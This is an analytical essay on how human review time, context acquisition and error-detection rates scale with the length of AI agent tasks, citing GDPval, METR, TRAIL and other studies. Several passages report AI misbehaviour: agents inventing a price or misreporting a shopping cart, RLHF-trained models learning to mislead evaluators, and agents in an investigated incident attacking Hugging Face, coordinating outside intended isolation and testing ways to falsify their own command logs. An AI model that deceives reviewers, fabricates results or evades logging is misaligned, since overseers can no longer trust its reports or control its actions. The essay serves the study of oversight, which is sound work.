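These verdicts took close reading and knowledge of the field. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, pointed out that the agent had tested a handful of signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen also recognised that the agent's method was very close to earlier published ones, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described different procedures. In the personality paper, David Africa found that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical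 of it, so the models could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

Kirgis and colleagues say that in-depth grading takes "days" per review, but they don't give the reviewers' hours. They give this time as one reason they could study only two papers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, so they had little background to learn. An expert new to these questions would have had to spend longer or check less.

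The task length is also imprecise, because the months of work produced whole papers and the agents got only one question from each. If a review took two or three working days, and a person would need three weeks to three months to answer the question, the ratio of review time to task time would be roughly 0.03 to 0.2. These are guesses, and the range is too wide to infer much about how review time grows with task length.

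NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran onto a tenth page and the limit was nine. The same paper could therefore take a minute to reject or days to assess. Ordinary conference review takes somewhere between the two. Kirgis and colleagues describe a reviewer with a few hours to spend and no stake in the question, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line.

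Bad writing probably added to the review time. Nguyen couldn't quickly tell what mattered, and Africa found the prose so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Kirgis and colleagues had already made the agents rewrite both papers to be easier to follow. They also had not sent reviewers the results of earlier trial runs, because those weren't good enough to be worth an expert's time.

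AI reviewers caught many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but they mixed the fatal ones in with many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Much of the value of the human reviews came from identifying the fatal faults.

### Review times across the studies

The table gives the time one reviewer takes to judge one deliverable or make one comparison. It excludes the time spent writing rubrics and the time other people spend on reviews.

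| Study | Task length | Kind of judgement | Review time | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | 6.7 hours on average (9.5 in another table) | Blind ranking of two or more deliverables | 1.8 hours | 0.27 (or 0.19) |
| Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues | 28.9 hours on average | Accept or reject, stopping at the first critical flaw | 11.4 minutes | 0.007 |
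| Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues | 28.9 hours on average | Comparison of two AI deliverables | 17.4 minutes | 0.010 |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 48 hours for a partial replication | Scoring against about 416 criteria | 12 hours assumed, "tens of hours" reported | 0.25 at 12 hours, 0.63 at 30 hours |
| Agents' research papers, Kirgis and colleagues | Not reported; months for the original papers | Full conference-style review by experts on the question | "Days" | Not known |

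These ratios measure different jobs, so they aren't a sound basis for fitting a growth exponent. Going from GDPval to the Remote Labor Index would give a negative exponent, implying that longer work takes less time to judge. None of the studies reports a detection rate, so a low ratio could mean that the faults were obvious, that the reviewers missed many of them, or both.

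## Learning the context before judging long agent work

Reviewers have to learn the background of a piece of work before they can judge it. GDPval's requests included that background, and reviews still averaged 109 minutes. In most jobs, some of the criteria for acceptable work aren't written down.

### What a reviewer has to know

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use for a task but that most outside experts don't have and the task description doesn't include. In their example of a bug in a software package, the package's maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty code quickly, and know whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough fix. Someone reviewing an agent's patch needs much the same knowledge to tell whether it fixed the cause or hid a symptom.

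Even small requests have unstated requirements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ticket prices varied by day and were different for Washington State residents. The agent assumed that the family lived out of state, and only two of the twelve participants noticed. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the assumption.

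The reviewer also has to know the source files and the wider codebase or literature. One reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study recognised that an agent's method was close to published ones only because he knew the earlier papers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer looking at a short list of changed lines after all the tests have passed. The list may not show the agent's riskiest decisions. In a large organisation's codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer depends on the evidence recorded by the surrounding tools.

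### Reading the deliverable or the trajectory

A reviewer needs only the deliverable to judge the work when it contains everything that judgment depends on. For example, a reviewer can judge a translation by comparing it with the original, without knowing which dictionaries the agent opened.

The trajectory matters when the agent could have changed something besides the deliverable. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025), a collection of runs by computer-using agents, checked whether each agent had made unrequested changes that somebody would have to undo. The trajectory also matters when the reviewer wants to know how far to trust the agent next time. *Annotrace* (2026) describes a run that ended in a correct answer after eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted. Someone about to give the agent a harder question would need to know about these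 problems, even though someone who only wanted the answer could ignore them.

A reviewer doesn't have to read every step of a trajectory. The *CUARewardBench* annotators labelled only the steps critical to success. They found bad actions in successful runs and good ones in failed runs, so a reviewer can't judge the steps by the result.

A reviewer can't always infer the result from the steps. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, then added two side dishes. The log recorded three items added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judging 1,302 runs by web agents could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

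*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares an automated checker with human labels and finds that they agree less on process than on outcome in all three of its settings, which it attributes to process being more subjective. It therefore makes sense to read the deliverable first and consult the trajectory to settle particular doubts. But a reviewer who doesn't know, for example, that residents pay a different price won't think to check whether the agent used the right one.

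### A fixed cost plus a running cost

A simple model separates the learning from the checking:

R = C + r × L

R is review time and L is task length. C is the time spent on context acquisition, and r is the hours of reading and checking for each hour of task length. Dividing by L gives the review ratio:

R / L = C / L + r

If C is fixed, the review ratio falls as tasks get longer, because C is spread over more hours, but it can't fall below r. The growth exponent at length L is rL / (C + rL), the share of review time spent reading and checking, so it approaches 1 on long tasks.

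C may grow with task length, though, because longer tasks tend to draw on more files, sources and earlier decisions. If C grows as L^g, the review ratio still falls towards r when g is below 1, stays constant when g is 1, and rises when g is above 1. The table shows the review ratio in four cases, all with r = 0.1 and one hour of context acquisition for a four-hour task.

| Task length | C fixed at 1 hour | C grows as L^0.5 | C grows in proportion to L | C grows as L^1.25 |
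|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 hours | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 16 hours | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 64 hours | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 256 hours | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The growth in the last column could occur if the reviewer has to understand how the parts of a project affect each other. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and twenty have 190. Most pairs in a well-designed system don't interact, which is one reason to expect review time to grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

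A reviewer who judges several pieces of work against the same background has to learn that background only once, so repeat reviews in GDPval should go faster. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 109 minutes were spent learning the background, a second attempt would take 69 minutes to review.

Part of C recurs with every case. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers compared pairs of plans for testing an AI agent, along with the code for each plan. They had a two-hour training session, then took an average of 68 minutes per case. Spread over 40 cases, the training would add three minutes to each, but for someone who judged only one case, it would raise the total to over three hours. Each case also came with an agent's source code and records of its runs, which the engineers would have had to read however much general training they had.

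### Contractors and maintainers

The best evidence that C can be large comes from people doing tasks rather than reviewing them. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix METR's own code. If missing context were the only reason, it would account for 80% to 94% of the contractors' time. These shares are upper limits, because the contractors may also have been less skilled or less motivated.

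A reviewer doesn't have to learn everything that a contractor does. For instance, the agent has already found the code that needs changing, so the reviewer only has to confirm that it's the right place. Suppose a maintainer could make a fix in 30 minutes and a contractor could make it in five hours. If an outside reviewer needs a third of the extra four and a half hours to learn the background, C is 1.5 hours. The reviewer would then spend three times as long preparing to judge the fix as the maintainer would spend making it.

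METR would count this as a five-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' time is a suitable measure of task length for agents too, because agents' results on METR's fixes matched their measured time horizons when the researchers measured length this way. If checking the fix takes 15 minutes once the reviewer knows the background, the review ratio is 0.05 for the maintainer and 0.35 for the outsider. This sevenfold difference between reviewers of the same patch is larger than most of the effects of task length in the table above.

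Review times from benchmarks could be misleading for everyday work. Kwa and colleagues say that METR's tasks usually need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project. A company's maintainers may review work quickly because they already know the code, but they are few and have other work. They may also lose some of this advantage if agents write most of the new code, since they would no longer learn it by writing it.

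### How long people take to read a trajectory

Several research groups have timed people reading the records of agents' runs. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the errors in 148 runs. Some runs were attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches and other tools, and others were attempts to fix bugs in public software projects. The annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run.

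A GAIA run took about 30 minutes to annotate and a bug-fixing run about 40. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to 110 and 120 minutes. The GAIA records averaged about 287,000 tokens (a token is typically about three quarters of a word) and the bug-fixing records 617,000. The bug-fixing records were therefore 2.2 times as long and took a third more time to annotate, which means annotation time grew roughly as record length to the power of 0.4.

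The fixed-plus-running model fits these two averages exactly with a fixed 21 minutes plus 3 minutes for every 100,000 tokens. The fit is weak evidence, because a line can be drawn through any two points and the two groups of runs involved different tasks and different kinds of agent. Reading 287,000 tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 14 hours. Much of the text in such records is formatting and repetition that an experienced reader can skip, but the annotators must still have chosen what to read.

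In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts had a narrower task. They read 184 records of failed runs by teams of AI agents and had to find the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined average of about 27 minutes per record.

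Most of these records were short. An algorithm generated 126 of the 127 agent teams, and those teams ran for at most ten steps, so at least 126 of the 184 records had ten steps or fewer. Half an hour is a long time to spend evaluating ten steps, and the experts needed it partly because they had to look outside the record. When an agent failed to find something on a website, they visited the site to check whether the information was there. They also had to follow each agent's approach and decide which of several mistakes mattered most. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

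The remaining team, a hand-built system called Magentic-One, produced records of up to 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues included its attempts at only 30 GAIA questions because the long records were too complex to annotate. This probably makes the average too low for long runs. Other studies of this kind will tend to have the same problem, since researchers have most reason to drop the records that would take longest to read.

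None of these figures is a review ratio, because the length of an agent's record can depend on whether the agent got stuck or worked efficiently, as well as on the length of the task.

### Coming back to a finished run

People who give an agent a long task tend to do something else while it runs, and then have to work out what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, studied this in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser and displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

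In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once. They liked the summaries and screenshots when they returned to a run, but many found the display repetitive and far too wordy. One said that if he didn't check a run immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". They also missed errors. On the aquarium question, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up a youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

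The second experiment tried three shorter summaries, which the researchers wrote by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at 525 seconds per task against about 390 with each of the others. The three summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else.

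For the third experiment, the researchers built the specification into the full display and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
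| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Finding an error took 15% less time with the new display, but the 95% confidence interval for g runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may have had no real effect. The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. Of the four effects, only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88).

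So a better display may help people find evidence faster without making them much better at judging it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have encouraged false confidence, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's record described it as met, even if it wasn't. They also point out that participants could use a browser and that many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences in results. Redoing a task is a reasonable way to check it when it takes a few minutes, but redoing a forty-hour task would defeat the purpose of giving it to an agent.

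### A record too large to read

Some records are so large that nobody can read more than a small part of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

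Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. If the three investigators worked 12 hours a day, they had ten minutes of one person's time for each transcript.

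The software store held about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with "zz", so the investigators kept only the 1.2 million entries that started that way. These were mostly fragments, which the investigators pieced together into the messages and files. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the steps in the attack. That search could have missed agents that used the board for other things, so OpenAI later searched for every transcript that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the first set.

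The investigators then had AI agents search the transcripts and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. This step accounted for most of an estimated $400,000 in computing credits. To check for gaps, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

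This check shows that the investigators had nearly all the relevant records, but not that they understood them. METR reports that the passages were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The AI agents used for the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages, which often didn't highlight the most important findings, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them the recorded agents had tested a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run.

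The investigators also needed context they could not have found by searching. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the data had been put together. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the agents' messages and reasoning, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They did not learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work.

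## How error detection changes as the work under review gets longer

Once reviewers know the background, they still have to find the errors. Longer work contains more of them, and a reviewer may also find a smaller share. The expected number of missed errors, M, combines the two effects:

M = λ × L × (1 − d(L))

Here λ is the number of serious errors per hour of task length, L is the task length, and d(L) is the detection rate for work of that length.

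Suppose an agent makes one serious error for every two hours of task length, so λ is 0.5. A 4-hour task then contains 2 errors on average, and a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.7 misses an average of 0.6 errors. A 32-hour task contains an average of 16 errors. If the detection rate falls to 0.4, the reviewer misses 9.6, which is 16 times as many on a task 8 times as long. At a detection rate of 0.7, the reviewer would have missed 4.8, so the extra length multiplies the missed errors by 8 and the lower detection rate doubles them.

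### Whether errors grow in proportion to length

The formula is simplest if λ is the same for short and long tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of agents that makes this assumption about fatal errors. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task (in human time) if it hasn't failed already. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with task length:

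P(success) = 2^(−L/h)

The 50% time horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This pattern would occur if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them made the whole task fail. The pattern would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

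Ord plotted these curves over METR's results for six agents on its first suite. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves and needed only one number per agent instead of two, though Ord judged the fit without a formal test. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. The model fitted human results less well. Under the model, people's 50% horizon of about an hour and a half implies a success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was over 20%.

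In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

P(success) = e^(−(L/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, a task eight times as long would contain only about 3.5 times as many fatal errors.

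But a falling hazard curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. It succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 33%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy half. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises within tasks.

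Zhao instead used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task, so two successes in two attempts should be as common as one success on a task twice as long. If double successes are more common than that, the hazard is rising.

Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models tested on METR's first suite. The evidence from the newer suite was weaker and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise might mean that errors compound during a task, or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.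 Either would mean more errors per hour of task length for a reviewer to find.

Proportional growth is therefore a reasonable default, but the true growth could be slower or faster. Success rates also reflect only whether an agent made a fatal error, so they leave out smaller errors that a careful reviewer would want to find.

### What people find when researchers know the errors

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which errors are present, so they usually plant some. In one study, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received three clinical trial reports, each with nine major and five minor errors added. The journal approached 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each trial report and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine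 major errors, or 29% to 33%.

The reviewers don't seem to have rushed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports average review times of 109 minutes for untrained reviewers and 117 minutes for trained ones in a *BMJ* trial that appears to be the same study. GDPval's graders took about as long.

People do better with spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports a similar rate for errors that people had made naturally, rather than planted errors, which might be unusually easy or hard to spot. Its participants each inspected one spreadsheet and together found 54 of 97 errors (56%).

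*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes experiments in which people found close to 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but far fewer of the same kinds of error in long formulas. This comparison is fairly direct, but it concerns the length of a formula, which may contain a few dozen symbols, and not the length of a whole spreadsheet.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people inspecting software code on their own find 40% to 60% of defects, and that they find fewer when an inspection is rushed or goes on too long, though it doesn't say how many fewer. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) similarly reports that, in records of ordinary code reviews, files later found to contain defects had been checked faster and by fewer reviewers.

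*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Google's Chromium OS project. The more directories a change touched, the lower the odds that reviewers caught the defect (odds ratio 0.76), and this was the best of the nine predictors that mattered. Reviewers caught more defects when they spent longer or had often reviewed the same file before. But the study was observational, and changes that touch many directories may contain subtler defects.

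Controlled experiments on long work are rare, partly because participants don't finish them. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether the order of files affects code review, using a five-file change with two planted bugs. The researchers expected a larger change to produce a stronger effect, but also expected more participants to drop out.

None of these studies compared short and long versions of the same work with the same kinds of error planted at the same density. The *BMJ* study and the spreadsheet averages show that reviewers miss many errors, but not that they miss a larger share of the errors in longer work. The formula and Chromium OS results suggest that they do. The fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in the example is an assumption.

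### Detection in work by AI

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. The researchers compared the output of two small models before and after this training. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. The evaluators, who included 35 people experienced in reading comprehension and 10 students who knew Python, had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

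The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators recognised as wrong. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The question-answering model had two versions, each trained with a different automated stand-in for human approval.

| Task | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward trained on judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
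| Questions, reward trained on general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the fall. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The models also weren't much better at the tasks after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of likely approval, the models misled people far less often. The models are long out of date, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary the length of the work. But the same people with the same time limit can evidently catch very different shares of errors depending on how the errors look.

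In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied longer work by recruiting PhD students to check AI-written research reports on questions from the students' own specialities. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check, so the students checked a sample of about 40 claims per report. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers, and four fifths of those contained a planted error.

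The students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching an error, their detection rate was between 51% and 76%, depending on how many of the sound claims they judged correctly. They later compared their verdicts with those of AI checkers, which gave reasons, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds. Some of that gain may have come from rechecking the same claims.

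Detection was much worse in a small experiment with an AI system that does scientific research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave reviewers one hour to find errors planted in a paper that the system had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four reviewers who had the paper and its code reported a total of 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Another four, who could also question AI assistants that searched the system's records, found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

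Four people per group is too few to give a reliable rate. Some of the 20 unmatched problems may also have been real faults that the researchers hadn't planted. Still, without help, an hour seems to have been far too little time to review a paper and a large codebase.

### Why the detection rate might fall with length

The simplest reason reviewers miss a larger share of errors in longer work is that their time is limited. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only eight hours' worth of work properly, and finds 70% of the errors in that part. In a 32-hour task with 16 errors, the reviewer checks a quarter of the work and finds 2.8 errors, a detection rate of 17.5%. Once the work exceeds eight hours, the reviewer misses every additional error. If the reviewer skims everything instead, the missed errors are spread more evenly through the work. The Chromium OS records support this explanation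 for code written by people. For AI work, Wen and colleagues and *DiscoveryAgent* show that reviewers with little time miss errors, but neither tested what happens when reviewers have more time.

Fatigue could lower the detection rate even with unlimited time, because attention may be worse on the hundredth claim than on the fifth. Some direct evidence of this for AI work comes from a pilot for *DeepFact*, in which people stayed focused for the first several claims and then got worse as the session went on. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the decline. Something similar may happen when people repeatedly approve an agent's actions.

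Reviewers may also look less carefully when errors are rare. Someone who has found fifty claims in a row correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. Length itself doesn't make errors rarer, but people tend to give longer tasks to better agents, which make errors less often. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewers become less careful when errors are rare. Nine major errors in one paper is far more than good work should contain, so the measured detection rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch an error in work with only one or two.

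Some errors are visible only to a reviewer who compares distant parts of the work. A method on page 3 and a result on page 40 may each look fine but contradict each other. Even a careful reviewer who reads every page once will miss the contradiction unless they remember the method when they reach the result. Two hundred claims form 19,900 pairs, too many for a reviewer to check.

The evidence on errors that involve distant parts of a work comes mostly from AI checkers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one on 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. The checker found 60% of them overall and 54% of the mistakes in cross-references, the lowest rate of any category, though the gap is small. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiments, all three AI auditors missed that someone had deleted a warning from a report. The evidence was in the agent's records but scattered across separate experiments. People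 can find contradictions between distant parts, as Nguyen did when reviewing an agent's paper for Kirgis and colleagues, but nobody has measured how often they do.

Omissions are hard to detect for a similar reason, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People rarely notice omissions in spreadsheets either.

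A checklist can help reviewers by listing what the work should contain. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist to judge whether 119 papers reported nine items properly. They judged an average of 6.4 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviews.

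Polished writing can hide errors too, and the evidence for this in AI work is fairly strong. After RLHF, the models in Wen and colleagues' study made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the models before RLHF usually failed the first. A process that looked reasonable also hid errors from participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. Longer work gives an agent more room to support a wrong conclusion, but no experiment has tested whether polish hides errors more effectively in long work than in short work.

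### Finding one error and finding them all

A reviewer can reject work at the first fatal error, as evaluators for the Remote Labor Index did, so long work might seem easier to review.

If errors occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of finding at least one is:

P(at least one found) = 1 − e^(−λ × L × d(L))

The chance of finding an error rises with the length of the work, L, as long as L × d(L) rises, where d(L) is the detection rate at that length. The detection rate therefore has to fall more slowly than length grows. If length grows eightfold, a detection rate of 0.7 would have to fall below 0.09 before finding an error became harder. A reviewer who can check only a fixed amount of work is no more likely to find an error when the work is longer, because the number of errors in the part they check stays the same.

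To accept work, the reviewer needs to know how likely it is to be sound when they have found nothing wrong. Under the same assumptions, that chance depends only on M, the expected number of missed errors:

P(no errors, if none found) = e^(−M)

The table applies both formulas to the opening example and adds a better agent, which makes an eighth as many errors per hour.

| Work under review | Expected errors | Detection rate | Expected number missed | Chance of finding at least one | Chance that work is sound if none found |
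|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hour task | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 75% | 55% |
| 32-hour task, same agent | 16 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 99.8% | 0.007% |
| 32-hour task, better agent | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 55% | 30% |

If the same agent does the longer work, the reviewer is almost certain to find a reason to reject it. But very little of that work is sound, so reviewing it is of little use. The better agent's 32-hour work contains no more errors than the original agent's 4-hour work, and the reviewer is less likely to find one.

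The case with the better agent is probably more realistic. If people give agents longer tasks only as the agents' horizons grow, the number of fatal errors per task need not rise, so a falling detection rate makes reviewers less likely to find even one.

A reviewer can find enough errors to reject a paper without finding all the ones that need correcting. *BMJ* reviewers who found three of nine major errors had ample grounds to reject the paper, but if the authors had corrected only those three, six would have remained. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in several studies of this kind found every planted error, and some found none.

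If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, an agent working at its 50% horizon makes an average of 0.69 of them per task. If a reviewer who catches 70% of fatal errors finds none, the chance that the work is sound rises from 50% to 81%. For a reviewer who catches 40%, it rises to 66%. To be 95% sure that the work is sound after finding no fatal errors, a reviewer would need to catch about 93% of such errors.

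## How many graders a long open-ended deliverable needs

Few reviewers are likely to catch 93% of fatal errors alone, so the natural remedy is to use several. This multiplies the hours of review, and the number of reviewers needed depends on how closely they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of deliverables that graders agree on can mislead, because graders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two graders each accept 10% of deliverables at random. They both accept 1% and both reject 81%, so they agree on 82%.

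Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two graders agree on 90% of deliverables, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Two graders who each accept half the work would get the same kappa with only 72% agreement.

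Kappa can mislead too, because when nearly all the verdicts are the same, it can be low even if graders usually agree. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared two grading rubrics for each of 45 questions and mostly preferred those from one source. Their kappa (in a version for three or more graders) was 0.03, but Gwet's AC1, which lopsided verdicts affect less, was 0.60.

### What GDPval's grading cost

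Agreement between GDPval's experts on whether a model's deliverable was better than a human's averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement as one minus the gap between two graders' scores, so if one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, that counts as half agreement. Two graders giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would average at least 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is at most (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.42.

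Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The best model in the paper won or tied 48% of its comparisons, while the best model in a later poster by Patwardhan and colleagues won or tied about 74%. The 71% agreement may therefore not hold for newer models.

OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks, and three experts compared each result with the human's. That makes 9 comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Each took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes at least 1,980 expert hours, or about a year of full-time work. If every comparison took 109 minutes, the average for a grader's first look at a task, the total would be about 3,600 hours. Graders who ranked several models' deliverables together would have saved some of this time.

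Professionals could do all 220 tasks in about 1,480 hours, or 2,090 using the paper's longer average. Grading a model on these tasks therefore takes about as much expert time as doing them, and possibly twice as much. Someone judging a single deliverable doesn't need nine comparisons, but three graders at 109 minutes each would still spend 5.5 hours in total, or 81% of the shorter average task length.

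OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less when grading capable OpenAI models. The grader is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't score them reliably.

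### Agreement on other long work

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept an agent's work. But no agent produced acceptable work on more than 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. Individual evaluators must have accepted slightly more than 2.5%, because they disagreed on 5.6% of cases. If they accepted 5%, kappa would be about 0.4. The evaluators seem to have been good at rejecting bad work, but the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that they would agree about work close to the pass mark.

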